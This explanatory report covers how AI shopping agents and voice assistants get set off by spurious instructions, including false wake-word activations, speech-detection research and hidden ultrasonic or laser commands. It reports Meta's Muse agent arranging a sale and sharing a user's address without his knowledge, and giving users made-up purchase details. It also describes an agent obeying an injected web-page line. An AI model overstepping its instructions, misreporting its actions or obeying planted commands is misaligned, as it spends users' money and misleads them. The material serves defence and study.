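# How AI agents that can spend money should check that an instruction was real and intended

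## Agents with buying power and the ways they can be set off by mistake

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions in other systems, such as opening web pages, filling in forms or sending email. Some agents can also buy things. Voice assistants like Amazon's Alexa have taken shopping orders for years, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Meta released general-purpose agents that can pay at ordinary online shops. If such an agent gets an instruction wrong, it can buy something the user didn't want. This can happen when it mishears a word, responds to a voice from the television or reads a misleading web page.

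Ordinary online shopping mostly avoids this problem because a shopper who clicks a button next to a price leaves fairly good evidence of wanting that item at that price. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls such clicks "a clear, auditable grant of intent". An agent gets less explicit material, such as a spoken sentence, a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a voice note. It has to work out whether anyone wants to buy anything, and if so, what and within which limits. The paper treats this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new kinds of checks.

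### What an agent needs in order to buy

An agent has buying power when it can cause a charge without the user typing payment details at the checkout. Products often combine several ways of giving an agent this power.

The crudest way to give an agent buying power is a stored card. The user gives the agent a card number, and the agent enters it on the shop's page much as the user would. The number works at any shop that takes the card, up to the card's limit. JPMorgan Chase now blocks agents from using its customers' credit cards this way, as PYMNTS reported in *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

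A connected shopping account is an existing retailer account that the user has linked to the agent. It often already has an address and a card on file. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), customers of some of the British firms working with Meta's agent Muse can connect an account so that Muse can look up a booking or reorder something.

A wallet holds the card and gives the shop a substitute for it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that once the user approves a purchase, the card network issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date, and neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card. Link, the wallet of the payments company Stripe, can issue a virtual card that covers only the approved purchase.

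Muse also has bank access through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to customers' bank accounts, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

### How far buying agents have spread

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, run inside ChatGPT and can keep working after the user closes the app. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for people on its $100-a-month plan and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A Dot can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user gives it access to. In the United States, subscribers on both plans can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026).

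More figures are public for Muse, which Meta released in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people had set it up, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits because volumes were higher than expected. Mark Zuckerberg gave these figures on a call with analysts, as reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). By 9 November the total had passed 11 million, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Muse launched in Britain later that month. These totals count people who set up Muse, who surely outnumber those who have bought something with it.

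There are many smaller products too. Stripe's head of consumer product told Konrad (2026), in *Data*, that Link powered about 200 agents by mid-October, up from about 70 in September. Link has 300 million users, and agents were still a small part of its business.

For now, Meta and OpenAI both require the user's approval before money moves. Meta says that every Muse purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. ChatGPT Wallet shows the items, the total and the card, and then asks for a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payments industry calls a purchase human-present when the user approves the final order, and human-not-present when the user sets limits for the agent beforehand and leaves. Constantin reported that OpenAI expects to move toward human-not-present purchases over time, with users handing over purchases entirely and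 setting limits on spending, categories or time periods.

### A household that orders coffee

Suppose Ruth and Sam live with their eight-year-old daughter, Ida. A smart speaker stands in the kitchen, within earshot of the television. Ruth has an agent that listens through the speaker, reads her email, browses the web and pays from a wallet holding her card. She mainly uses it to order coffee. "The usual" means a one-kilogram bag of beans from a particular roaster, for $24. Sam may order the usual on Ruth's account. Ida and guests may not order anything.

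A spurious trigger is anything that the agent takes for an instruction to buy or pay although the account holder gave no such instruction. Five kinds could reach this kitchen:

- A sound mistaken for a command: the speaker wakes during a conversation about a coffee morning at school, and the agent places an order.
- Real speech from someone without authority: Ida asks for the usual plus a tin of hot chocolate, or a character in a television drama orders coffee and the agent obliges.
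- A command planted by an attacker: somebody outside the family arranges for the speaker to pick up an order that no one in the kitchen gave.
- Text that the agent reads and obeys: while comparing prices, the agent opens a page containing a line aimed at shopping agents, and adds a grinder to the basket.
- A real instruction that the agent misreads or exceeds: Ruth asks for the usual, and the agent buys a case of twelve bags because each bag costs less that way.

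The misread instruction belongs on the list because Ruth never asked for twelve bags. Some of the other categories overlap. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text or sound placed in what an agent reads or hears so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The term covers both the planted command and many cases of obeyed text, but keeping the two separate is still useful because a microphone and a web browser need different defences. Some misleading pages also have no attacker behind them, because some shops simply write confusing pages.

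Researchers have counted how often voice assistants wake when nobody addressed them. For the newest agents, the public evidence is patchy and mostly concerns exceeded or misread instructions. In September 2026 a Muse user, Matt Robb, posted screenshots in which the agent negotiated the sale of an item he had listed on Facebook Marketplace, agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, all without his realising that anyone was coming. Meta began an investigation. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on ones it already had. Because this was a sale, Robb was not charged for anything by mistake, but an agent that can close a sale unnoticed could presumably make a purchase the same way if nothing stopped it at the checkout. Reuters' *As Meta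 bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that internal Meta posts also describe Muse giving users made-up information about purchases.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026) that even the most advanced models failed more than a third of the time on ShellBench, a test of everyday agent tasks drawn from more than 10 million anonymised real interactions. That figure doesn't measure unwanted charges, because in many failures the agent presumably buys nothing.

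### Four questions before money moves

A safeguard against false triggers must help establish at least one of four things: whether there was an instruction, who gave it, what it meant, and whether it covers this exact payment.

The coffee morning conversation fails the first check because nobody gave an instruction. Ida did give one for hot chocolate, but it fails on who gave it, as do the planted command and the line on the web page, because none of the three came from Ruth or Sam. The case of twelve bags fails on meaning. If Ruth approves one bag at $24 and the roaster's checkout adds a $15 delivery charge, the agent has understood her correctly, but the payment still falls outside what she approved.

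A safeguard can settle one of these questions without settling the others. Software that recognises Ruth's voice helps establish who spoke, but it does nothing about the twelve bags. A spending limit covers the amount, which is only part of the last question. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a case that such a limit would miss. A company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and its agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller. That purchase would be well within the card's limit but not covered by the approval. For Ruth, the equivalent would be a $19 bag from a roaster she has never heard of.

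The same goes for protecting the card number. A token or a single-purchase virtual card keeps a thief from reusing Ruth's details, but it doesn't show whether she wanted the goods. GeekRadar gives the example of an order for shoes in the wrong size, which looks plausible on an approval screen because the total is right.

Agents that act on their own initiative make the first question harder. OpenAI's announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checking the shop's price-match policy, and starting a refund request once the user approves. The user didn't ask for any of this, so the approval is the only instruction, and it shows intent only if the user understood what they were approving.

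This suggests that the four questions are not equally important. If Ruth looks properly at a finished order and says yes, it hardly matters that the agent originally misheard the radio, because her yes is a fresh instruction covering that exact payment. But even perfect hearing and voice recognition can't correct an order that went wrong at the checkout. Her approval is only a reliable check if she looks properly, and South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and warns that they will start approving by reflex.

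### Who is this, and is it allowed?

Authentication and authorisation are often confused because they sound alike. Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorisation establishes whether that person or piece of software may do a particular thing. If the kitchen speaker correctly identifies Ida's voice, authentication has succeeded, but the agent should still refuse her order because she isn't authorised to place it. Sam's voice is equally easy to identify, but he is authorised to order the usual and not a $900 espresso machine.

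When an agent tries to buy something, the shop or bank needs to know that the software is the agent it appears to be, that the person behind it is Ruth, and that she meant to delegate this task. South observes that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and argues for replacing this impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the agent identifies itself as an agent and proves what its user allowed. Signed mandates, which are digital records of what a user let an agent buy, are one way to provide that proof.

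Many shops fall short of this. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that a shopper who has logged in once never has to verify anything again, so the retailer assumes that every later order comes from the same person. Painter's company stands to gain from more identity checks, but his description fits a lot of everyday shopping. The shop authenticates Ruth when she creates her account and treats every later order as authorised, whether it comes from her, her agent or somebody who has got hold of her phone.

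### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Any check that sorts real orders from spurious ones will sometimes accept a spurious order (a false accept) and sometimes reject a real one (a false reject). Making a given check stricter usually reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

This example, which uses invented numbers, applies the same check at two settings to 1,000 coffee orders from households like Ruth's. Of those orders, 950 are genuine and 50 are spurious.

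| Setting | Genuine, let through | Genuine, stopped (false rejects) | Spurious, stopped | Spurious, let through (false accepts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 931 | 19 | 40 | 10 |
| Strict | 855 | 95 | 48 | 2 |

The lenient setting has a false reject rate of 2% (19 of 950) and a false accept rate of 20% (10 of 50). The strict setting has a false reject rate of 10% and a false accept rate of 4%. Moving from lenient to strict prevents eight unwanted parcels but refuses 76 more orders for coffee that these households wanted.

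The strict setting looks even worse from the user's side, because 95 of the 143 orders it stops are genuine, which makes about two in three interruptions false alarms. If spurious orders were rarer, say 5 in 1,000, the same check would stop about 100 genuine orders to catch roughly five spurious ones. People who see that many false alarms will probably learn to approve stopped orders without checking them, and the check will then no longer protect them. An error rate therefore means little without an estimate of how often spurious triggers occur, and the companies selling these agents rarely publish that number.

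The amount of money at stake matters as well as the error rates. Ruth can return an unwanted $24 bag or drink it, so she may well prefer the lenient setting, but she might not if the purchase were of Muse's average size. For the company, the number of users matters too. If 10 million users each made one purchase, and one in a thousand of those purchases were spurious, there would be 10,000 unwanted orders, worth about $2 million at $200 each.

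False rejects are already a practical problem for buying agents. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, it warned that some websites may block agents unintentionally, and that fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases and decline or cancel them. It is working with several fraud-detection firms to reduce this. Some companies block agents on purpose. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. An effective blanket ban prevents all false accepts, but it also rejects every genuine order from an agent.

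## How often voice assistants respond when nobody asked

The microphone in Ruth's kitchen speaker is always on. Its software has to ignore the radio, the dishwasher and the family's conversation until somebody says the wake word, the word or phrase (such as "Alexa") that makes a voice assistant start recording and processing speech. A false activation happens when an assistant wakes or responds although nobody addressed it. Most false activations lead to no purchase, because the assistant finds no usable request in what follows and goes quiet again. But a remark at the coffee morning or a line from a television drama can become an order only if there is a false activation first.

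### From a sound to a request

How commercial speakers work is mostly secret. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) got an unusually close look in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* by analysing the software and network traffic of a first-generation Amazon Echo. They bought the speaker in 2017 and it ran software from October 2019, so Amazon may have changed all of its settings since.

The first check ran on the Echo itself. A small speech recogniser compared incoming sound with the wake word and gave it a score between 0 and 1. The recogniser had to be small because the speaker had little computing power. The model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, and recognition still used about half the processor's time. If the score was above 0.57, the Echo accepted the sound as its wake word. If the score was between 0.1 and 0.57, the Echo treated the sound as a near miss,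 kept its light off and uploaded nothing.

While the Echo was playing music or handling a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, probably because the speaker's own sound masks part of the user's voice, so real wake words score lower and Ruth would otherwise have to shout over her music. As a result, a phrase scoring 0.5 would wake the Echo in the middle of a song but not in a quiet kitchen. Another remedy is to have the detector discount the sound the device itself is making. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), which describes a detector for speech addressed to a device, cites earlier work in which this reduced false rejects during playback by 56%.

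Developers choose such thresholds by deciding how many mistakes of one kind they will accept. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), for example, used the setting that missed the fewest real wake words while keeping false alarms to at most 0.5 an hour on a set of trial recordings. Its detector examined a 1.5-second stretch of sound every tenth of a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so the limit allowed about one false alarm in 72,000 judgements. Even that rate can add up to several false alarms a day.

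Once the Echo accepted a sound as its wake word, its light came on and it began uploading audio, starting from about half a second before that sound. A more powerful recogniser in Amazon's data centres, added in May 2017, then checked for the wake word again. Amazon told companies that build Alexa into their own products that if this second check finds no wake word, it directs the device to close the audio stream and switch off its light. On the Echo, this took one or two seconds in all. If the second check also wrongly accepted the sound, ten seconds or more of conversation could go to Amazon.

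Amazon's system returned a transcript of the request and worked out a response only after the second check. At this point, many assistants also need to judge whether the words were device-directed speech, meaning speech meant for the assistant rather than talk between people or sound from a television. The transcript alone may not be enough to tell, because a line of television dialogue can produce a clear sentence that would make sense as a command.

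Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft also used a second check in the cloud. Xiaomi's speaker also seemed to upload sounds it had narrowly rejected, without turning on its light, so that the larger recogniser in the cloud could overrule the rejection.

Two checks in a row tend to make related mistakes, because a phrase that resembles "Alexa" to a small recogniser will often resemble it to a large one. If their mistakes were unrelated and each let through one wrong sound in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. For several of the wake words that Schönherr and colleagues tested, the cloud check accepted about half of the accidental triggers that had got past the speaker's own check. This split is approximate because they inferred it mainly from how long the light stayed on. Microsoft's Cortana did far better, with only 8 of 197 accidental triggers getting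 past its second check. A second check also adds false rejects. If each of two independent checks wrongly refused 3% of real wake words, the assistant would miss nearly 6% of them.

### Recognising an advertisement or a live broadcast

None of this helps when an advertisement really contains the word "Alexa", because even a better recogniser would detect it. Amazon handles this with acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of how particular recordings sound. According to VentureBeat, Amazon's software divides the sound into a grid of short time windows and frequency bands, measures the energy in each cell, and reduces the pattern of rises and falls to a string of bits. Two recordings of the same advertisement give similar strings even if one came through a television across a noisy room.

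Amazon can do this in advance for advertisements it knows about. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, its guide for advertisers, Amazon asks for the final audio at least 12 business days before a television campaign starts. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined could hold only 50 fingerprints. Amazon replaced about 40 of them each week, mostly with those of advertisements for its own products that were then on air. If a sound matched one of the 50, the speaker could ignore it without waking. Amazon kept a larger collection in the cloud, and a match there made a speaker that had already woken turn off again.

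Amazon can't get the audio of a live broadcast in advance, so its system looks for the same sound arriving from many homes at once. If a presenter says "Alexa", speakers in many homes upload that sound at almost the same moment. Amazon's software compares each incoming request with a sample of the others arriving around that time. According to VentureBeat, a match with at least two other customers is enough for the system to treat the sound as a possible media event and examine it more closely. When the number of requests with the same audio fingerprint suddenly peaks, Amazon tells the devices to stop. It also keeps the fingerprint for a while so that the system can recognise the sound when people watch the programme later.

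Amazon said that this on-the-fly method could prevent 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding to an unexpected broadcast, as Fortune (2018) reported before that year's Super Bowl. At that rate, if a programme reached a million speakers, between 100,000 and 200,000 would still respond. Schönherr and colleagues also saw their Echo report matches with commercials that weren't in its database. A false match could presumably make a speaker ignore a genuine request.

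Fingerprints work only on sounds that occur in more than one home, so they are useless against a conversation in Ruth's kitchen and probably not much better against a film that hardly anyone else is watching. For those cases, Amazon has worked on recognising television sound in general. One of its systems used the slightly different times at which a sound reaches an Echo's microphones to tell a stationary source, such as a television, from a person moving around. After training on 311 hours of recordings, it improved Alexa's recognition of media sound by 8% to 37%, depending on the type of audio.

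### What happens in front of a television

Two teams measured false activations in 2020 by playing recordings to smart speakers. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours from 12 Netflix shows, including *The Office*, *Grey's Anatomy* and *The West Wing*, to Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon speakers in laboratories in Boston and London. They filmed the speakers' lights and recorded their network traffic. They used the subtitles to identify what had triggered each speaker, and excluded every case in which a character had said the wake word.

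Averaged over all 12 shows, Microsoft's Cortana speaker and a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had the most false activations, at 0.40 an hour each. Apple's HomePod had 0.38. The highest rate for one device on one show was 0.95 an hour, for Google's Home Mini with *The West Wing*. That show has a lot of dialogue, about 145 words a minute, and shows with more dialogue generally caused more activations. Unclear speech seemed to matter too. The drama *Narcos* caused the most activations per word spoken, mostly through its Spanish dialogue and poorly pronounced English.

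At 0.40 false activations an hour, a household that has the television on for four hours a day would get between one and two a day. Even a television left on around the clock would cause fewer than ten. The much higher figure of 19 a day, which was widely quoted and which The Independent put in a headline in February 2020, came from the team's preliminary findings. In July 2020 the researchers replaced those findings with the ones above, saying that they had improved their method of analysis.

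The team repeated most of the experiments 12 times, and most activations appeared in fewer than a quarter of the repeats. The same line from the same episode sometimes activated a speaker and sometimes didn't. Dubois and colleagues suggest that small random differences in the recorded sound may be responsible, or that some speakers may learn from false activations, since the Amazon devices activated less often as the experiments went on. However, about a fifth of the Home Mini's activations appeared in more than three quarters of the repeats.

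Many activations lasted long enough to capture a short spoken order. Ida would need about 3 seconds to ask for the usual and a tin of hot chocolate. Half of the HomePod's activations lasted at least 4 seconds, and one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds.

Schönherr and colleagues played a wider range of material to 11 smart speakers in a soundproof room, using 24 hours from each of five television shows, four news programmes and several collections of recorded speech. They played every sample twice, replayed each suspected activation ten more times to confirm it, and excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a closely related word, such as "computerized". One of the collections, CHiME, contains recordings of real four-person dinner parties in people's homes. It is the closest match in either study to the sound of Ruth's kitchen, so the table shows it separately.

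| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 288 hours of television, news and read speech | Average per 24 hours | Accidental triggers in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Alexa | 99 | 8.3 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 6.4 | 3 |
| Amazon | 57 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 3.6 | 0 |
| OK/Hey Google | 16 | 1.3 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 0.7 | 1 |

Overall, these wake words had fewer accidental triggers at the dinner parties than in the other material, which the researchers attribute to fewer words per hour. But "Amazon" and "OK Google" had more accidental triggers at dinner than with television. One day of recordings is too little for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that television isn't a perfect substitute for family conversation.

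Most triggers were phrases that sounded like the wake word, such as "commuter" for "Computer" or "OK, cool" for "OK Google". A ringing telephone also set off "Amazon", and a car horn set off "Alexa", but about six hours of environmental noise without speech produced no triggers.

The two studies report very different rates for Apple's speaker. The HomePod's 0.38 activations an hour in the first study would be about nine a day, compared with fewer than one a day in the second. Apple may have improved its software in between, and the two teams played different shows. Different counting rules must also account for some of the gap. Schönherr and colleagues counted a trigger only after replaying it successfully, whereas Dubois and colleagues counted every activation, including the many that hardly ever recurred. About 75% of the Amazon and Google triggers in the Schönherr study worked in at least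 four of ten replays, probably because the researchers had already filtered out many of the unreliable ones.

Both studies also leave out of their error counts the times when someone on a broadcast says the wake word. The speaker has detected the word correctly, but nobody in the room has addressed it. In 96 hours of American news, Schönherr and colleagues recorded 12 accidental triggers for "Amazon" and another 62 cases in which someone on the programme said the word itself. Forty-nine of those were about the company and 13 about fires in the rainforest. A family that used this wake word and watched a lot of news would have far more unwanted activations than the published error rate suggests.

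### Follow-up requests without a wake word

Many assistants keep listening for a short time after they answer, so that the user can continue without repeating the wake word. This removes the best evidence that somebody is talking to the device. A wake-word detector listens for one fixed pattern of sound, but a follow-up can be any sentence, including one meant for another person. Suppose Ruth asks the speaker for today's price of the usual order, hears the answer, and says "get two, we're nearly out". She might be talking to the agent, or to Sam, who is about to go to the shop.

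In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues at Apple (2024) tried to solve this by analysing the follow-up together with the user's first request and by accounting for uncertainty in the transcription. A speech recogniser usually produces several possible transcriptions of what someone said, but normally passes on only the best one. The researchers gave a language model the eight best transcriptions of the follow-up, each with a confidence score. Very different transcriptions can be a sign that the speech was not meant for the assistant.

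The test used recordings of about 1,300 volunteers who worked together on tasks such as crossword puzzles and asked an assistant for help. Human annotators marked whether each follow-up was meant for the assistant, and about four out of five were not. The table shows how often the best version of the system treated talk between people as a request at two settings, one that rejected 10% of genuine follow-ups and one that rejected 5%.

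| Information given to the model | False accepts at 10% false rejects | False accepts at 5% false rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up only, best guess | 11.4% | 29.9% |
| Follow-up only, eight guesses | 8.3% | 25.6% |
| First request and follow-up, best guess for each | 6.1% | 18.3% |
| First request, and eight guesses for the follow-up | 4.8% | 16.7% |

Context helped more than the extra guesses did, and together they cut false accepts by more than half when the system was set to reject 10% of genuine requests. Out of 1,000 follow-ups in these proportions, 200 would be genuine. At that setting, the best system would accept 180 of those and about 38 remarks meant for somebody else, so roughly one response in six would still be unwanted. If Apple decided that rejecting 10% of genuine requests was too annoying and lowered the rate to 5%, about two in five responses would be unwanted.

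The participants were volunteers doing set tasks, so the proportions in an ordinary home could be quite different. The study also suggests that a language model may need training to detect when someone is talking to it. When the researchers only described the task to their model, without training it on examples, it accepted 46.7% of the talk between people as meant for it, and adding the first request raised that to 74.7%. The model was Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, and a current model would probably do better without training.

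Apple has continued this work. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) trained a compact detector to imitate a much larger speech model, so that it could run efficiently. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false accepts and false rejects are equally common, improved by 26% for requests with a wake word and by 19% for follow-ups. Those are relative gains, so Ruth can't use them to work out how often her speaker will interrupt.

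Television also sets off these detectors by mistake. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, the rate of false triggers rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on. The most common cause was people on screen asking each other questions, which have much the same intonation as questions to a voice assistant.

### Learning from what users do next

Users' reactions often indicate whether a voice assistant was right to respond. After a false activation, they say "stop" or ignore the answer, and if the assistant misses a real request, they usually repeat it. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a system built at Samsung that uses these reactions. After the speech is transcribed, the system judges whether the user meant to activate the assistant. When the user's reaction suggests that this judgment was wrong, the system stores a short description of the circumstances,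 such as the kind of background noise and the speed of the speech, and takes it into account in similar situations later. The descriptions stay on the user's device.

The researchers tested the system on 3,667 interactions from a commercial voice assistant. Human annotators had labelled 2,358 of them as intended and 1,309 as unintended. The system scores how likely each activation is to be unintended and blocks it only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes this check more lenient, whereas on the Echo it made the check stricter. The figures for blocked requests below come from the 2,258 intended interactions with some complication, such as background noise or unclear pronunciation.

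| Threshold | Unintended activations let through: without memory | With memory of past mistakes | Genuine requests blocked: without memory | With memory of past mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 44.69% | 56.84% | 20.95% | 6.82% |
| 0.90 | 74.56% | 59.28% | 10.85% | 6.51% |
| 0.95 | 97.17% | 82.05% | 0.22% | 2.79% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the memory stopped about 200 more of the 1,309 unintended activations and blocked fewer genuine requests. At 0.85, it let through about 160 more unintended activations than before, but cut the share of genuine requests blocked from 21% to 7%. The system had become more lenient at 0.85, which doesn't mean it had become worse at telling unintended activations from genuine requests. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on whether the assistant can spend money.

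Even at its best, the version with memory let more than half of the unintended activations through. The comparison with the version without memory also has limits. That version was Qwen3-14B, an open language model given instructions but no special training, so the study doesn't show how the new system compares with the detector in any Samsung product. Some of the interactions in the test had also supplied the descriptions in the memory. To avoid this overlap, the researchers set aside 180 other interactions that the version without memory had got wrong, and the version with memory got 54% of those right. But any system that answered differently would have corrected some of them, because all 180 were failures to begin with. Some users may also have contributed to both groups, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would do with a new customer.

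Of the 3,667 activations in the study, 1,309 (36%) were unintended, but that share isn't a reliable estimate of the overall rate. The study doesn't describe how Samsung selected the interactions, and a company studying a problem will often collect more examples of it than a random sample would contain.

### Assistants built on language models

The newest voice assistants are a harder case because they listen throughout a conversation, even while they are talking. This design, called full-duplex speech, lets a user interrupt or change her mind halfway through a sentence. It also means the assistant could take anything anybody says in the room as part of the conversation.

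Early versions often responded to speech that wasn't meant for them. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants by playing two kinds of artificial speech while they were answering: the user briefly talking to somebody else, and another person talking in the background. In both cases, a good assistant would carry on with its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, in a version from December 2024, responded to 91% of the side remarks and 93% of the background speech. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Live ignored the side remarks but responded to 70% of the background speech. Amazon's Nova Sonic did best overall, responding to 10% of the side remarks and 1% of the background speech.

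Nova Sonic's good result at ignoring sounds such as a television is unsurprising, because it also ignored most real interruptions. When the user interrupted with a new request, it responded only 24% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o Realtime.

More recent systems are better at staying quiet. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested how assistants respond when, partway through a request, the user speaks to another person or somebody else talks in the background. It measured how often the assistant stayed silent during the stray speech and, when it did, how often its eventual reply included nothing from that speech. The last column below multiplies the two rates to show how often an assistant got both right.

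| Assistant | Stayed silent | Reply then free of the stray speech | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 98.5% | 75.4% | 74% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 93.5% | 73.8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 79.0% | 81.3% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 68.5% | 79.9% | 55% |

The second column of results is more worrying for an agent that can buy things. If Ruth is ordering the usual and Sam calls across the kitchen to ask Ida whether she wants hot chocolate, the agent might wait until Ruth has finished and then add hot chocolate to the basket. Until then, nothing the agent did would have shown Ruth that it had treated Sam's question as part of her order.

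The clips in this part of the test were artificial, and another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the replies. The results may also make the assistants look slightly better than they are, because some of their silence could be slowness rather than good judgement. In a separate test, the same four assistants started to answer at the right moment, once it was their turn, only 28% to 41% of the time.

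Tests on real recordings produced similar results. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of volunteers who wore Meta's AI glasses and followed loose scripts in offices, cars, parks and streets. One part of the test mixed 582 pieces of side talk with 500 real requests, and the assistant had to ignore the side talk and act on the requests. An assistant that ignored everything would score 54%, and GPT-4o Audio scored only 66.0%. GPT-5 working from a written transcript scored 73.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.2%, or 91.4% when it reasoned before answering, which added nearly a second to the delay.

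The researchers, most of them at Meta, also built two versions of their own model. The version that received a single combined audio signal from the glasses' microphones scored 85.4%. The version that also received an additional microphone signal, which preserved some information about where each voice came from, scored 93.9%. This suggests that knowing the direction of a voice may help a kitchen speaker as much as a more capable language model would, though the task is easier for glasses because the wearer's mouth is always in the same place.

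In a group conversation, the assistant also can't rely on listening for one user. In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 artificial conversations among three or four people and an assistant called Aria. Each contains one request that Aria should answer and nobody else resolves, along with remarks about Aria, remarks to other people, and people thinking aloud. They made two versions of each conversation, one in which the speaker addresses Aria by name and one in which only the context shows who the request is for.

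When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations as text with the speakers labelled, its response rate was 64 percentage points higher for requests that used the assistant's name than for those that didn't. The eight openly available speech systems that listened to the audio showed no significant difference, so hearing their name doesn't seem to have prompted them to respond. A shopping agent built on such a system couldn't rely on its name as a wake word unless a separate detector listened for it.

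### The missing figures from real homes

All of these numbers come from laboratories, volunteers or interactions that a company selected. The most useful figure for Ruth would be the number of false activations per household per day in ordinary use, and how many of them lead the assistant to do something. Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung could probably estimate this from their own records, but none of them seems to have published a figure. They have mostly published relative improvements or the share of devices that stay quiet during a broadcast.

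Legal settlements also don't show how often voice assistants activated by mistake for any one customer, only that it happened often enough to lead to lawsuits. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims that its assistant had recorded private conversations after mistaking other speech for its wake word, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval. Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024.

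Some customers can count their own assistant's accidental activations, because their accounts list the recordings it made. Dubois and colleagues compared the lists in Amazon and Google accounts with what their cameras and network logs had captured, and the two matched. Amazon also labels some entries as audio that was not intended for Alexa. Apple and Microsoft gave customers no such list at the time, so a HomePod owner would have had to count activations by watching the device's light.

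## Commands that people cannot hear or do not notice

Somebody can also wake a smart speaker on purpose with a hidden voice command, a sound that a machine takes for a spoken command but that people nearby cannot hear or do not understand. If one reached Ruth's kitchen, the speaker's wake-word check and the larger one in the cloud would probably both accept it, because the signal they examine would contain the word "Alexa" and a request for coffee. Since 2017, researchers have got such commands into dozens of speakers, phones and language models. Only one of the main studies seems to have tested an order for goods, and it stopped before the purchase was complete.

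### Why a machine registers what a listener misses

A microphone turns the movement of a tiny membrane into an electrical signal, and it distorts the sound slightly in the process. If the sound is too high for people to hear, this distortion can create lower frequencies in the range of ordinary speech. Those frequencies exist only inside the device, so the recording contains a voice even though people in the room heard nothing. The small microphones in phones and speakers also react to light, so a beam of varying brightness can produce the same kind of signal as a voice.

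Speech software can also pick up commands that people miss, because it learns to match patterns in a recording to words, and some of those patterns sound to people like hiss or a slight echo. People also listen selectively. Someone at a noisy table can follow one voice and ignore the others, while a model processes the whole recording. A model that both analyses audio and follows spoken requests cannot reliably distinguish a recording it should work on from a person giving it instructions.

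### Signals outside human hearing

Four studies between 2017 and 2023 showed that attackers can send inaudible commands in several ways. *DolphinAttack* (2017) sent them through the air as ultrasound, which is sound too high for people to hear. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues used laser light in *Light Commands* (2020). SurfingAttack, which Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects* describes, sent ultrasound through a tabletop to a phone lying on it. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, from 2023, used the victim's own loudspeaker to send commands to the victim's microphone, so the attacker did not have to be nearby.

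| Attack | Devices | Range | Examples of actions | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | 7 speech systems on 16 platforms | Under 2 metres | Starting a video call, playing music, changing a car's navigation | None listed |
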